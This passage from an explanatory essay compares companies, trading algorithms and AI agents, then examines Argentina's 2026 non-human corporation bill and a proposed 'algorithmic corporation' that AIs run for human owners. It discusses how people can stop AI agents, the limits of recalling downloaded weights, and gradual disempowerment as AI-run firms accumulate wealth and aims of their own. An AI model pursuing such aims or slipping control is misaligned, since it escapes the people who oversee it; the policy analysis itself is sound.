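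| How faithfully they copy | Poorly, because much depends on particular people and imitators have to guess | Exactly for the code, but a copy may not stay profitable | Exactly for the weights, though behaviour also depends on instructions, memory and tools |
| How quickly they are replaced | Half of listed companies disappear in about ten years | An owner can switch one off in seconds, but telling skill from luck can take decades | Developers release new versions within months, and users can start or stop copies in seconds |
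| How much they depend on people | For labour, customers, money and management | For design, money and permission to trade, but not for each decision | For chips, electricity, money and legal authority, and less and less for labour |
| Where people can stop them | Charters, courts, lenders and the arrest of managers | Exchanges, licensed brokers and cancelled trades | Developers, data centres, banks and the businesses they deal with |

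Exact copying removes one obstacle to cumulative selection, but it does not create the differences that selection needs. A million identical agents are still one variety. New varieties mostly come from developers, who train a model, test it and decide whether to release it. This is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. Breeders choose most of the traits they get, but they can also get traits they did not want, such as the trouble breathing that some dogs bred for flat faces have.

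Control over AI agents is also less concentrated than control over trading algorithms. A rule in an exchange's computer can stop a trading program, but an agent can send emails, write software, hire people and make payments through many companies. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers but cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Anyone running that model still needs chips and electricity, which are harder to hide in large quantities than a file.

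### Giving AI agents a company

Legal scholars have discussed companies run by software since at least 2018, when Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* appeared. Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026) reports that Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill on such companies in late May 2026. President Javier Milei defended the bill in a public dispute with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned against it. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposed "non-human corporation", which could hold assets and sign contracts without human shareholders.

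This sounds like the ownerless company in Alexander's essay, but the draft kept people involved. Even its most independent kind of company needed a human representative for any act that required a person's signature, and setting one up required a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations. After objections, the government decided in August to change the rules on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). Critics were still calling the plan a laboratory of "artificial impunity" in late September, according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

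*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a similar legal form for nearly the opposite reason, which is to make AI agents easier to hold responsible. If 17 copies of one model hire agents built on two other models, and together they break into a neighbour's network, a court may struggle to tell which agent did it or who should pay.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable people own and AIs run. Like any corporation, it is a legal person. A public register lists its owners and the digital keys that prove an agent is acting for it. The owner gives full authority to an AI manager, which can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anyone who deals with an agent can check its authority against the register almost instantly. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents to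 use an A-corp for significant dealings with the public, and should penalise businesses that fail to check an agent's authority.

This is a sensible plan for tracing harm to an owner. It would give regulators a counterpart to the licensed broker in share trading, and a court could seize an A-corp's money. An agent without an A-corp would find it harder to buy computing time, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. But the owner might have little money, and criminals could still sell computing time to unregistered agents.

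Arbel and colleagues also want each A-corp to become a single agent with consistent goals, so that fines and rewards influence it. Suppose its manager is a copy of a model instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy is trying to book one to Copenhagen. The manager has reason to limit what the second copy can spend. If it fails to do so, the two may waste the company's money on competing plans. Arbel and colleagues expect companies that waste money this way to run out of it and of computing power, leaving the ones whose agents share goals.

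Evidence from human firms gives some reason for caution, because badly organised companies can last for decades and luck has a lot to do with which ones survive. Selection might work faster among A-corps, but it would favour consistent goals whether or not those goals were good for people. Yudkowsky's reply to the comparison with companies relied partly on employees disagreeing and refusing to go to extremes. An A-corp that worked as intended would have fewer of these conflicts, so it would come much closer than Intel or the East India Company to having aims of its own.

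One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AIs accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues answer that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, perhaps to a few AI developers. A-corps would at least be visible, so governments could tax them and share the money. People would still have the vote and could ban A-corps from critical industries or limit their size.

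The strength of this argument depends on whether people could still use those powers after AI had taken over most work. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because they think voters' influence depends partly on the economy's need for them. A tax that a legislature passed while A-corps were small would be much safer than a plan to tax them once they were rich. Human ownership is another safeguard, because an owner can withdraw all the money and close the company. But Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of a profitable A-corp might rationally let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The owner would also lose more by closing the A-corp as its earnings grew.

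Countries would also have to agree on the rules. Standard Oil escaped Ohio's court by moving to New Jersey, and an A-corp could register abroad much more easily. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's A-corps only if they meet minimum standards. A large country could enforce such standards without a treaty by barring its banks and data centres from serving companies that fall short.
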